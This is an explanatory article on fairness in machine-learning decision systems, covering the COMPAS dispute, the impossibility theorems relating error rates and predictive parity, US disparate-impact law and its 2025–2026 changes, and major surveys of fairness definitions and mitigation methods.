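ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

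Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, whose products include Northpointe's software, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica had itself published the predictive values, 63 and 59 percent, so much of the dispute was about which figures to judge the software by.

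*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica built its data set in a way that overstated reoffending, at 45.1 percent of defendants instead of 36.2 percent. The error affects the predictive values Northpointe relied on but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why the error rates had to differ

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained the dispute with an equation that connects four of these quantities. The derivation, which she omits, takes only a few steps. It starts with a group of N people with base rate p. TPR, FPR and PPV are the group's true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value.

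1. The group has pN people with the outcome and (1 − p)N without it.
2. The number of true positives is TPR × pN.
3. PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. FPR is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome.

The N cancels, which leaves:

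FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the lending example, PPV and TPR are 0.8 in both groups. Group A has a base rate of 0.5, so its false positive rate is (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, so its false positive rate is (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05. The lender cannot equalize the false positive rates while the base rates differ and PPV and TPR remain at 0.8 in both groups.

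The equation made some gap in the COMPAS error rates unavoidable but did not determine its size. If PPV and TPR had been the same for both races, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, 72 percent compared with 52 percent of the white defendants who did.

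The one exception is a lender that approves nobody who would default. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates. If it also approves 80 percent of creditworthy applicants in each group, it satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. It still does not satisfy sufficiency, because the refused applicants in group A would be more likely to repay than those in group B.

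Chouldechova also calculated the effect of closing the gap in false positive rates while keeping a higher-risk label equally reliable for both races. COMPAS would then miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28 percent. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ. Giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would raise the label's predictive value for them to about 70 percent, compared with 59 percent for white defendants, so a Black defendant with the label would be more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with the same label.

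Unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a court gave no jail time to defendants labeled low-risk and a year to everyone else, then under Chouldechova's formula, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 0.21 years (about 11 weeks) more than white defendants who would not reoffend. She calls this disparate impact, which she defines more broadly than the law does, as any unintended and disproportionate harm to a group.

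### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
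- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

If scores are not calibrated, a judge or loan officer has an incentive to read the same score differently depending on a person's group. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

The theorem states that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model can predict every outcome perfectly. For the proof, let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score over a whole group equal to its base rate p, so in each group:

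(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the same values of x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation, and many pairs of values satisfy it. For example, if a lender's two groups of applicants have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and creditworthy applicants have an average score of 0.8 in both, the equation gives average scores of 0.20 and 0.05 for applicants who would default.

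A model can meet the conditions when base rates are equal, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as their score, but then the scores don't distinguish between people.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other conditions. A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so the groups' averages differ whenever their base rates do. Balanced scores then produce different averages too, unless the model gives people with and without the outcome the same average score.

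### How close a model can come

A court or lender might accept small gaps instead of requiring exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a model nearly meets all three of their conditions, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. As the permitted error shrinks to zero, the permitted departure from one of those two cases also shrinks to zero. This version of the theorem does not establish whether a lender could achieve a gap of, for example, five percentage points with its own data.

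In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that letting the two predictive values differ by up to five percentage points allowed a "quite large" range of error rates for Black defendants. To equalize the error rates completely, the predictive values would have to differ by about 11 points. In the lending example, giving group B the same error rates as group A would reduce group B's predictive value to 50 percent, 30 points below group A's. The conflict is milder in the COMPAS data because the base rates there differ by 12 points, compared with 30 in the lending example.

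Individual fairness and demographic parity can also be approximately compatible. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a model meets their condition, the gap in selection rates between two groups can't exceed the earthmover distance between them. This is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. In the example with 1,000 people, 80 percent of the minority would have to move from low scores to high scores. If people with low and high scores are at a distance of 1, the gap can reach 80 percentage points. If society regards them as much more alike, at a distance of 0.1, individual fairness alone limits the gap to 8 points.

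Benítez-Peña and colleagues review methods for balancing group and individual fairness, and write the group metrics as differences that should be close to zero. They also show how the two kinds of fairness conflict when a lender adjusts the outputs of a finished model. If the original scores differ between groups, equalizing selection rates means treating people with the same score differently depending on their group.

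### What the proofs leave open

The theorems apply to any method of prediction, including human judgement, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not remove the conflict. Some metrics can still be satisfied together. The lender, for example, meets both equal opportunity and predictive parity, despite base rates of 50 and 20 percent.

The proofs also do not show which metric a court or lender should choose, or whether meeting any of them is enough to be fair. Moral philosophers later took up these questions. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a way of handling the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

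The proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. Courts record arrests, and Chouldechova points out that many offenders are never caught, citing FBI figures that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the groups' recorded base rates may differ even if their true rates are the same. The metrics would then conflict when measured against arrests, although they need not conflict when measured against actual offences.

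Kusner and colleagues argue that the incompatibility becomes irrelevant if a model predicts a quantity that group membership does not affect. This changes the target but does not refute the theorems, because their model would face the same conflict as any other if it were measured against the original outcomes.

Hardt and colleagues showed that no metric based only on groups, predictions and outcomes can distinguish between two situations they constructed. In the first, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the second, the most accurate score uses income alone, and income happens to differ between the groups. Groups, scores and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations, so any such metric has the same value in both. To tell them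 apart, an auditor has to know what the model's inputs mean and what causes them.

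## From 2016: the definitions tested against United States law

An auditor has to look at how developers built a model to know what its inputs mean. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which appeared before the major fairness surveys, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined the steps of building a model to find where discrimination can enter. They then asked whether Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, could cover such discrimination.

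A developer first chooses a target variable, the quantity the model will predict. An employer looking for "good" employees has to define "good" by something it records, such as sales or length of stay. If women have tended to leave a company sooner, perhaps because of how managers treated them, a model that predicts length of stay will rank women lower than one that predicts sales would.

The model then learns from past cases, each labelled with its recorded result. St George's Hospital Medical School in London built an admissions program from its own earlier decisions, which had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities, and the program repeated the pattern. Records can also leave people out. Boston collected pothole reports through an app on residents' phones, which risked overlooking neighbourhoods where fewer people owned smartphones.

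Features are the facts about each person that the model uses. An employer that relies heavily on the reputation of an applicant's college may pass over capable people from groups that seldom attend prestigious colleges. Relevant features can also act as proxies, which reveal a person's group even when the data do not record it. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that there is no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must correlate with a protected attribute to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify using it anyway.

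Most of these problems arise without any wish to discriminate, so a claim of disparate treatment rarely fits them. Disparate impact fits better, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, which is what models are designed to do. If managers gave Black employees unfairly low ratings, a model can forecast those ratings accurately, and the employer can offer that accuracy as a defence. Barocas and Selbst concluded that better technical practice would not be enough and that the law would have to re-examine what "discrimination" means.

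### A disparate-impact case, step by step

Congress wrote the current test into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs equally well and has less disparate impact. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the same sequence for a person refused a loan.

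Suppose this test applies to the lender in the earlier example, which approves 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Its selection ratio of 0.4 fails the four-fifths rule, but that alone does not make the lender liable.

At the first step, the plaintiff has to identify what caused the gap. If the lender combines a model's score with a minimum income, the plaintiff normally has to show which of the two caused it. If the lender advertises its minimum income, many people in group B may never apply, and the applicant figures would not include them.

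Courts then usually ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 30 percentage points would arise by chance less than once in 10,000. If each group had only 10 applicants, and the lender approved five from A and two from B, the ratio would still be 0.4, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in three. A lender that approves 50 percent of 10,000 applicants in one group and 45 percent of 10,000 in the other passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.9, although chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

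Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, say the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. They describe it as a rule of thumb that applies only to employment and is meant for regulators with limited resources.

At the second step, the lender would present evidence that its score predicts repayment. In both groups, the people it approves are far more likely to repay than the people it refuses. If a court accepts this defence, the case then depends on whether a better model exists. If the lender has no such evidence, it loses at this step.

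Fairness software usually leaves all of this out. Watkins and colleagues trace the mistake to a 2015 computer-science paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined "disparate impact" as a selection ratio of 0.8 or less. Several toolkits, free or commercial packages for checking models, copied the threshold. One of them, Aequitas, even applied it to false positive rates, but Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold. Together the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022. This is some of the best evidence for Carey and Wu's claim that missing legal knowledge leads to error, because the error is visible in widely used software. It does not show how many companies relied on the number in a legal dispute.

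### What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

Computer scientists can contribute most at the third step, because developers can often train many equally accurate models that approve different people. The table compares the lender's model with a hypothetical alternative.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 50, of whom 40 repay | 36, of whom 36 repay |
| Approved in group B | 20, of whom 16 repay | 34, of whom 20 repay |
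| Total approved | 70, of whom 56 repay | 70, of whom 56 repay |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80% and 80% | 72% and 100% |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 80% and 80% | 100% and 59% |

With the alternative model, the lender makes as many loans and has as many defaults as with the current one, but the gap in selection rates almost disappears. The alternative violates equal opportunity and predictive parity, both of which the current model satisfies. A plaintiff could therefore use the law's comparison of selection rates to argue for a model that does worse on two other fairness metrics.

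No real lender could build this alternative to order, since it would need to know in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues asked how far such alternatives exist in principle. They measure a model's value to a firm as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates over all applicants, and λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. They proved that a model with equal selection rates and at least the same value exists if, and only if, the original model's value is no higher than

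U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and BR₁ and BR₂ are their base rates. Group 1 has the higher base rate. The number of people who would repay is n₊, and the number who would default is n₋.

If λ is 1, the current model has a value of 0.69 and the limit is 0.77, so an equally valuable model with equal selection rates is possible. If λ is 13/7, which ranks models by their number of correct decisions, the current model has a value of 0.60 and the limit is 0.57, so no such model exists. The alternative in the table is still possible because its selection rates differ by two points.

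Laufer and colleagues think the limit will seldom help a firm in court, because it applies only to models that are already very accurate. The lender reaches the limit with 86 percent of its decisions correct, so the limit may matter more than they suggest when base rates differ widely. The two sides could also dispute how much a firm loses from a default compared with a missed customer, since this is a business judgement.

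A plaintiff cannot prove that a less discriminatory algorithm existed just by producing a model that does better on the available records. For example, a rule could approve only the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone in its new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap in selection rates on the new data, but it would be useless for lending. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably project to be at least as accurate, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They favour judging past conduct by the data the firm had before it used the model, because one of two models may do better on later data even though the firm had no way to tell them apart beforehand.

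They also proved that deciding whether any better model exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical time. A firm with full information about its applicants can still efficiently find a model close to the least discriminatory one, so the difficulty is little excuse for ignoring a large improvement.

Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each model and repeatedly sampled up to 100 of them, each time choosing the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and testing it on another. On census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the average gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. One type of model, the random forest, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less so. On a small set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search had no reliable effect. Even on the census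 data, the search picked the model with the smallest gap on the second set only 30 to 73 percent of the time. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later turned out to be less discriminatory.

The definition is still unsettled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, but counts a model as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for each group. The alternative in the table would not qualify, because the share of correct decisions in group B falls from 92 to 86 percent.

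### "Disparate treatment" and "procedural fairness"

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object to how computer scientists use other legal terms. Many technical papers equate disparate treatment with a model's use of a protected attribute. Xiang and Raji reply that courts ask whether someone acted with discriminatory intent, and a model has no intent.

They are right that a column in a data set does not settle the legal question, but they may understate the risk. A person decides what a model uses, and courts can find disparate treatment in an explicit rule even without hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were accurate, but the Supreme Court still held that the employer had discriminated by sex.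 A lender that charged one sex more because a model predicted that group would default more often would face a similar argument.

Computer scientists have also used "procedural fairness" to describe the choice of a model's input features. Xiang and Raji call this narrow and misguided. In law, the term refers to how an institution reaches and reviews its decisions. A lender could use only features that everyone considers fair and still give applicants no reason for a refusal, no chance to correct a wrong record and no one to appeal to.

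In describing the third step of a disparate-impact case, Xiang and Raji mistakenly write that an employer is liable if the plaintiff "cannot" establish a less discriminatory alternative. Liability at this step requires the plaintiff to establish one.

### Correcting a disparity without discriminating

Two aims of discrimination law conflict here. Under anticlassification, decision-makers should not sort people by race or sex at all. Under antisubordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that sometimes means treating groups differently. A lender that accepts a lower score from group B to equalize approval rates serves the second aim but goes against the first.

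US law leans towards anticlassification. The 1991 ban on race-norming also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. This rules out one of the simplest ways to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, at least in hiring.

New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit.

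Some computer scientists and lawyers took *Ricci* to mean that a company may not correct a model after seeing biased results. Xiang and Raji report a narrower reading by the law professor Pauline Kim and others, who stress that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for a particular exam. A developer who changes a model before anyone has applied does not take an earned result away from any identifiable person.

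Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argued in 2020 that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm. Suppose years at the same address predict repayment for one racial group but not for another. A model could use race to decide how much weight to give those years, without counting race itself for or against anyone. Hellman distinguishes this from setting a lower pass mark for one race. Using race this way could improve accuracy for both groups, but two people with identical files could still receive different scores because of their race, and a court might not accept that.

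*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made such arguments riskier. The Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang and Raji's statement that universities could treat race as one factor among many was correct in 2019, but the ruling made it out of date. The ruling concerned universities, not employers or lenders, but the federal government has since relied on it to attack disparate impact more widely.

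### Federal law since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), this one directed agencies to give enforcement a low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the rules under Title VI. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, civil rights groups argue that the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law.

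In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which bind recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has also issued a final rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). These rules once addressed cases like the health-care tool that underestimated how sick Black patients were, because they did not require proof of intent.

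For employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. They conclude that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. They would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and they read each step of the test in the employer's favour:

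- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, with enough factual detail from the start of the case.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The plaintiff's alternative must be equally effective, including in its cost.

On this reading, the lender's evidence that its scores predict repayment would easily meet the second step. Barocas and Selbst had worried that predictive accuracy would be too strong a defence, and under the opinion that defence succeeds almost automatically.

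The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It treats aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both requirements at Duke Power. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court's ruling did not depend on intent.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former EEOC leaders think employers take a risk by relying on the opinion.

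The EEOC has acted on it anyway. It rescinded two older guidance documents on 30 June and, in October, submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule from the federal code.

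### Private lawsuits and state law

Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally let applicants join an age-discrimination claim as a group. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

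More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. These arguments concern the first step of the test, where the plaintiffs must connect a particular practice to the gap. No one could tell from a selection ratio calculated across thousands of employers which feature, if any, had caused the gap. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

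States can keep their own disparate-impact rules, but Colorado has already dropped part of its plan. Its 2024 AI act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October, Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that the state had suspended enforcement after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court.

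Colorado's draft rules of 6 October include requirements for meaningful human review. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that businesses have too little time to comply. The Attorney General has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding.

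Federal pressure on the states also continues. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has barred employers since 1 January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent.

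### The legal standing of the metrics

The federal changes most weaken the legal argument for demographic parity, which usually relied on agencies treating unequal selection rates as evidence of discrimination. Agencies are now abandoning that approach. The changes weaken the argument for equalized odds and predictive parity less, because the first step of a disparate-impact case never depended on them. Both can still help a court judge whether a test works equally well for different groups.

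Measuring selection rates remains useful because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that unequal results can be evidence of intentional discrimination, and private plaintiffs and some states still rely on them. But acting on the measurements has become riskier. In the Office's view, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. A developer who picks the model with the smallest racial gap from 100 equally accurate ones could fall under that description. Yet the Office also accepts that a plaintiff can win by showing that an employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact, and the opinion gives developers little help in reconciling these two positions.

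Measurement may also become harder. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports employers file on the demographic make-up of their workforces. A company could still collect the figures itself, but it might hesitate to create records that either side could use against it.

A company cannot safely rely on the present administration's view alone. Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so by the time a court rules on a loan refusal from 2026, the agencies could have changed their position again.

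## From 2018: what the major surveys contain

While legal scholars tested fairness metrics against US law, computer scientists collected them into catalogues and surveys. In February 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a conference tutorial titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*. By "politics" he meant that the definitions reflect competing values and interests. A court that uses COMPAS may care most about the positive predictive value of a high-risk label, but a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate. Narayanan treated arguments about formulas as partly arguments about values, so at least one early catalogue avoided the gap that Carey and Wu describe. Researchers still cite the tutorial, for example in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025).

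In *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin explained about 20 definitions of fairness and applied most of them to a single model, which they had trained on German credit records. The model was fair under some definitions and unfair under others. Mehrabi and colleagues drew on the paper for their own explanations.

The catalogue by Mitchell and colleagues, from the same year, lists group and individual definitions of fairness. Alves, Bernier and colleagues call this list exhaustive in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*. The catalogue is also the best of the three on hidden assumptions. It lists the choices a developer makes before any metric applies, such as the goal of the system and the people it covers. Most metrics assume that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else, and that the same mistake does the same harm to everyone. Counts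 of true and false positives therefore leave out that refusing a loan can hurt the applicant's family too, and that it may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one.

### Sources of bias

Mehrabi and colleagues wrote the broadest of the well-known surveys. The September 2019 version lists 23 types of bias and arranges them around a loop in which data shape an algorithm, the algorithm affects what users do, and users produce the next round of data. For example, a search engine puts some results at the top, people click on those results most, and the engine counts the clicks as evidence that the results are popular.

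*ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in 2021. In a revision from about that time, Mehrabi and colleagues reduced the list to 19 types and placed each one in the loop.

| Part of the loop | Types of bias |
|---|---|
| Data to algorithm | Measurement, omitted variable, representation, aggregation, sampling, longitudinal data fallacy, linking |
| Algorithm to user | Algorithmic, user interaction, popularity, emergent, evaluation |
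| User to data | Historical, population, self-selection, social, behavioral, temporal, content production |

Measurement bias comes from using a poor stand-in for what is being measured. COMPAS used a person's earlier arrests, and those of friends and family, as signs of risk, although police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. Representation bias comes from an unrepresentative sample. Of 2,399 people who had publicly shared their genetic data from the company 23andMe, 87 percent were European and 2 percent African. Aggregation bias comes from applying one pattern to groups that differ. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, vary with sex and ethnicity in complicated ways, so a single model may suit few patients well.

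Historical bias is harder to classify as an error. In 2018, when women led only 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, an image search for women chief executives returned few pictures of women. Mehrabi and colleagues say it is worth considering whether a search engine should reflect that reality, but do not discuss how to decide.

The exact number of types means little because the categories overlap. Mehrabi and colleagues describe sampling bias as similar to representation bias. In 2019 they took five of the 23 types from a website that teaches data analysis. The revision drops three of those five: cause-effect bias (mistaking correlation for causation), observer bias (researchers' expectations influencing a study) and funding bias (researchers slanting results to please a sponsor). It also treats Simpson's paradox, where a trend disappears or reverses once an analyst splits the data into groups,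 as a kind of aggregation bias. Developers can still use the list of types as a checklist.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), by Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth, is a shorter survey that grew out of a research workshop. They name three main causes of unfairness. The first is that the training data may record past prejudice. The second is that a model that minimizes its average error will fit the majority best, because the majority contributes most of the cases. The third is the need to experiment to get data, since a lender can learn whether a neglected group repays only by making some risky loans. The survey is mainly for researchers looking for open problems, such as whether a system made of several fair parts is itself fair.

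### Lists of definitions

Mehrabi and colleagues kept the same ten definitions in both versions. The table applies them to the lender from the earlier example.

| Definition | Requirement | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | Not met |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Met |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | Not met |
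| Treatment equality | Equal ratios of false negatives to false positives | Met: 10/10 and 4/4 |
| Test fairness | People with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome | Depends on the scores |
| Fairness through awareness | Similar people receive similar predictions | Depends on who counts as similar |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model does not explicitly use a protected attribute | Depends on the model's inputs |
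| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction would be the same if the person belonged to another group | Depends on the causal model |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who share certain legitimate factors | Depends on which factors are legitimate |
| Fairness in relational domains | The definition takes account of social and organizational ties between people | Depends on the ties |

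Only the top four can be settled from the lender's counts. Several of the others require a judgement, such as which factors a lender may legitimately consider, and Mehrabi and colleagues give little guidance on it. They also list fairness through unawareness without a warning beside it, although their own example of redlining by ZIP code shows why it can fail.

The survey ends by calling for researchers to combine the definitions into one, and suggests that this could help with the conflicts between them. A combined definition could settle which condition a developer should give up, but it could not make equalized odds and sufficiency both hold for groups with different base rates, because the proofs rule that out for any imperfect model.

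In their October 2020 preprint, Caton and Haas cover 16 metrics, more than Mehrabi and colleagues, and put them in a common notation. They sort the group metrics into four families. Parity-based metrics compare selection rates, and metrics based on the confusion matrix (the table of true and false positives and negatives) mostly compare error rates. Calibration-based metrics compare outcomes among people with the same score, and score-based metrics compare average scores. A fifth family, distribution-based metrics, covers individual and counterfactual fairness. Caton and Haas match the parity, confusion-matrix and calibration families to independence, separation and sufficiency, respectively.

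Alves and colleagues work through the calculations for the main definitions of fairness, using 12 invented job applicants, five women and seven men. Unlike most surveys, theirs also covers the conflict between fairness and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data.

### Methods for reducing unfairness

Most of these surveys sort methods into pre-, in- and post-processing. Caton and Haas divide them further into 11 areas.

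| Area | What a developer does |
|---|---|
| Blinding | Makes the model's results insensitive to a protected attribute, or leaves the attribute out |
| Causal methods | Maps which variables affect which others, often to find proxies |
| Sampling and subgroup analysis | Selects training cases differently, or looks for groups the model treats badly |
| Transformation | Rewrites the input data so that they reveal less about a person's group |
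| Relabelling and perturbation | Changes recorded outcomes or other values in the training data |
| Reweighing | Gives some training cases more weight than others |
| Regularization and constraint optimization | Adds a penalty or a limit for unfairness to the training procedure |
| Adversarial learning | Trains a second model to guess the protected attribute, and penalizes the main model when the guess succeeds |
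| Bandits | Treats decisions as repeated trials and learns from each result |
| Calibration | Adjusts scores to match how often the outcome occurs in each group |
| Thresholding | Changes the cut-off score, sometimes separately for each group |

Caton and Haas describe the difficulties of each area but decline to rank the methods, and they call for a structured review to compare them. *A Review on Fairness in Machine Learning* (Pessach and Shmueli, 2022) may be more useful to a reader who has to pick a method, because it compares the mechanisms to work out which ones suit which situations. Mehrabi and colleagues organize much of their account by type of task instead, so a specialist in machine translation or clustering can go straight to the relevant work. They describe, for example, a model that exaggerated an imbalance in its training data when it labeled people in photographs. Men filled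 33 percent of the cooking roles in the training data but only 16 percent in the model's predictions.

Caton and Haas also cover regression, recommendation systems, clustering and language, and describe ten software projects. Unlike most loan decisions, a recommendation system can be unfair to two different groups, the people who receive the recommendations and the people whose products it recommends.

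Their survey ends with four dilemmas:

- Making a model fairer often makes it less accurate, although some of the lost accuracy may have come from discrimination in the first place.
- Researchers disagree about which kind of fairness matters most, and cannot satisfy every kind at once.
- Researchers optimize metrics on a few convenient public data sets, with little knowledge of the organizations and policies that shape real decisions.
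- Simple tools let more people build models, but the tools for checking fairness still assume expert users.

### The case against equal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel wrote a more argumentative survey, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They examined three common approaches: ignoring protected attributes, equalizing error rates or other measures across groups, and calibrating scores. They found statistical problems with all three. Their objection to equal error rates is the most influential part of the survey.

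Suppose the lender in the earlier example knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least 50 percent. In group A, 50 people have an 80 percent chance and 50 have a 20 percent chance. In group B, 20 people have an 80 percent chance and 80 have a 5 percent chance. The expected results match the earlier ones, with false positive rates of 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. The lender has held everyone to the same standard, and the rates differ only because the groups have different mixes of risk.

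To raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent, the lender would have to approve about 13 more people in that group, and about 12 of them would default. It would be lending to people in group B with a 5 percent chance of repaying while refusing people in group A with a 20 percent chance. Defaulting can ruin a borrower's credit record, so the extra loans could hurt the group the lender wanted to help. The lender could instead lower group A's rate to 5 percent, but it would then have to reject about 37 of the 50 people in group A who have an 80 percent chance of repaying, while approving everyone in group B with the same chance.

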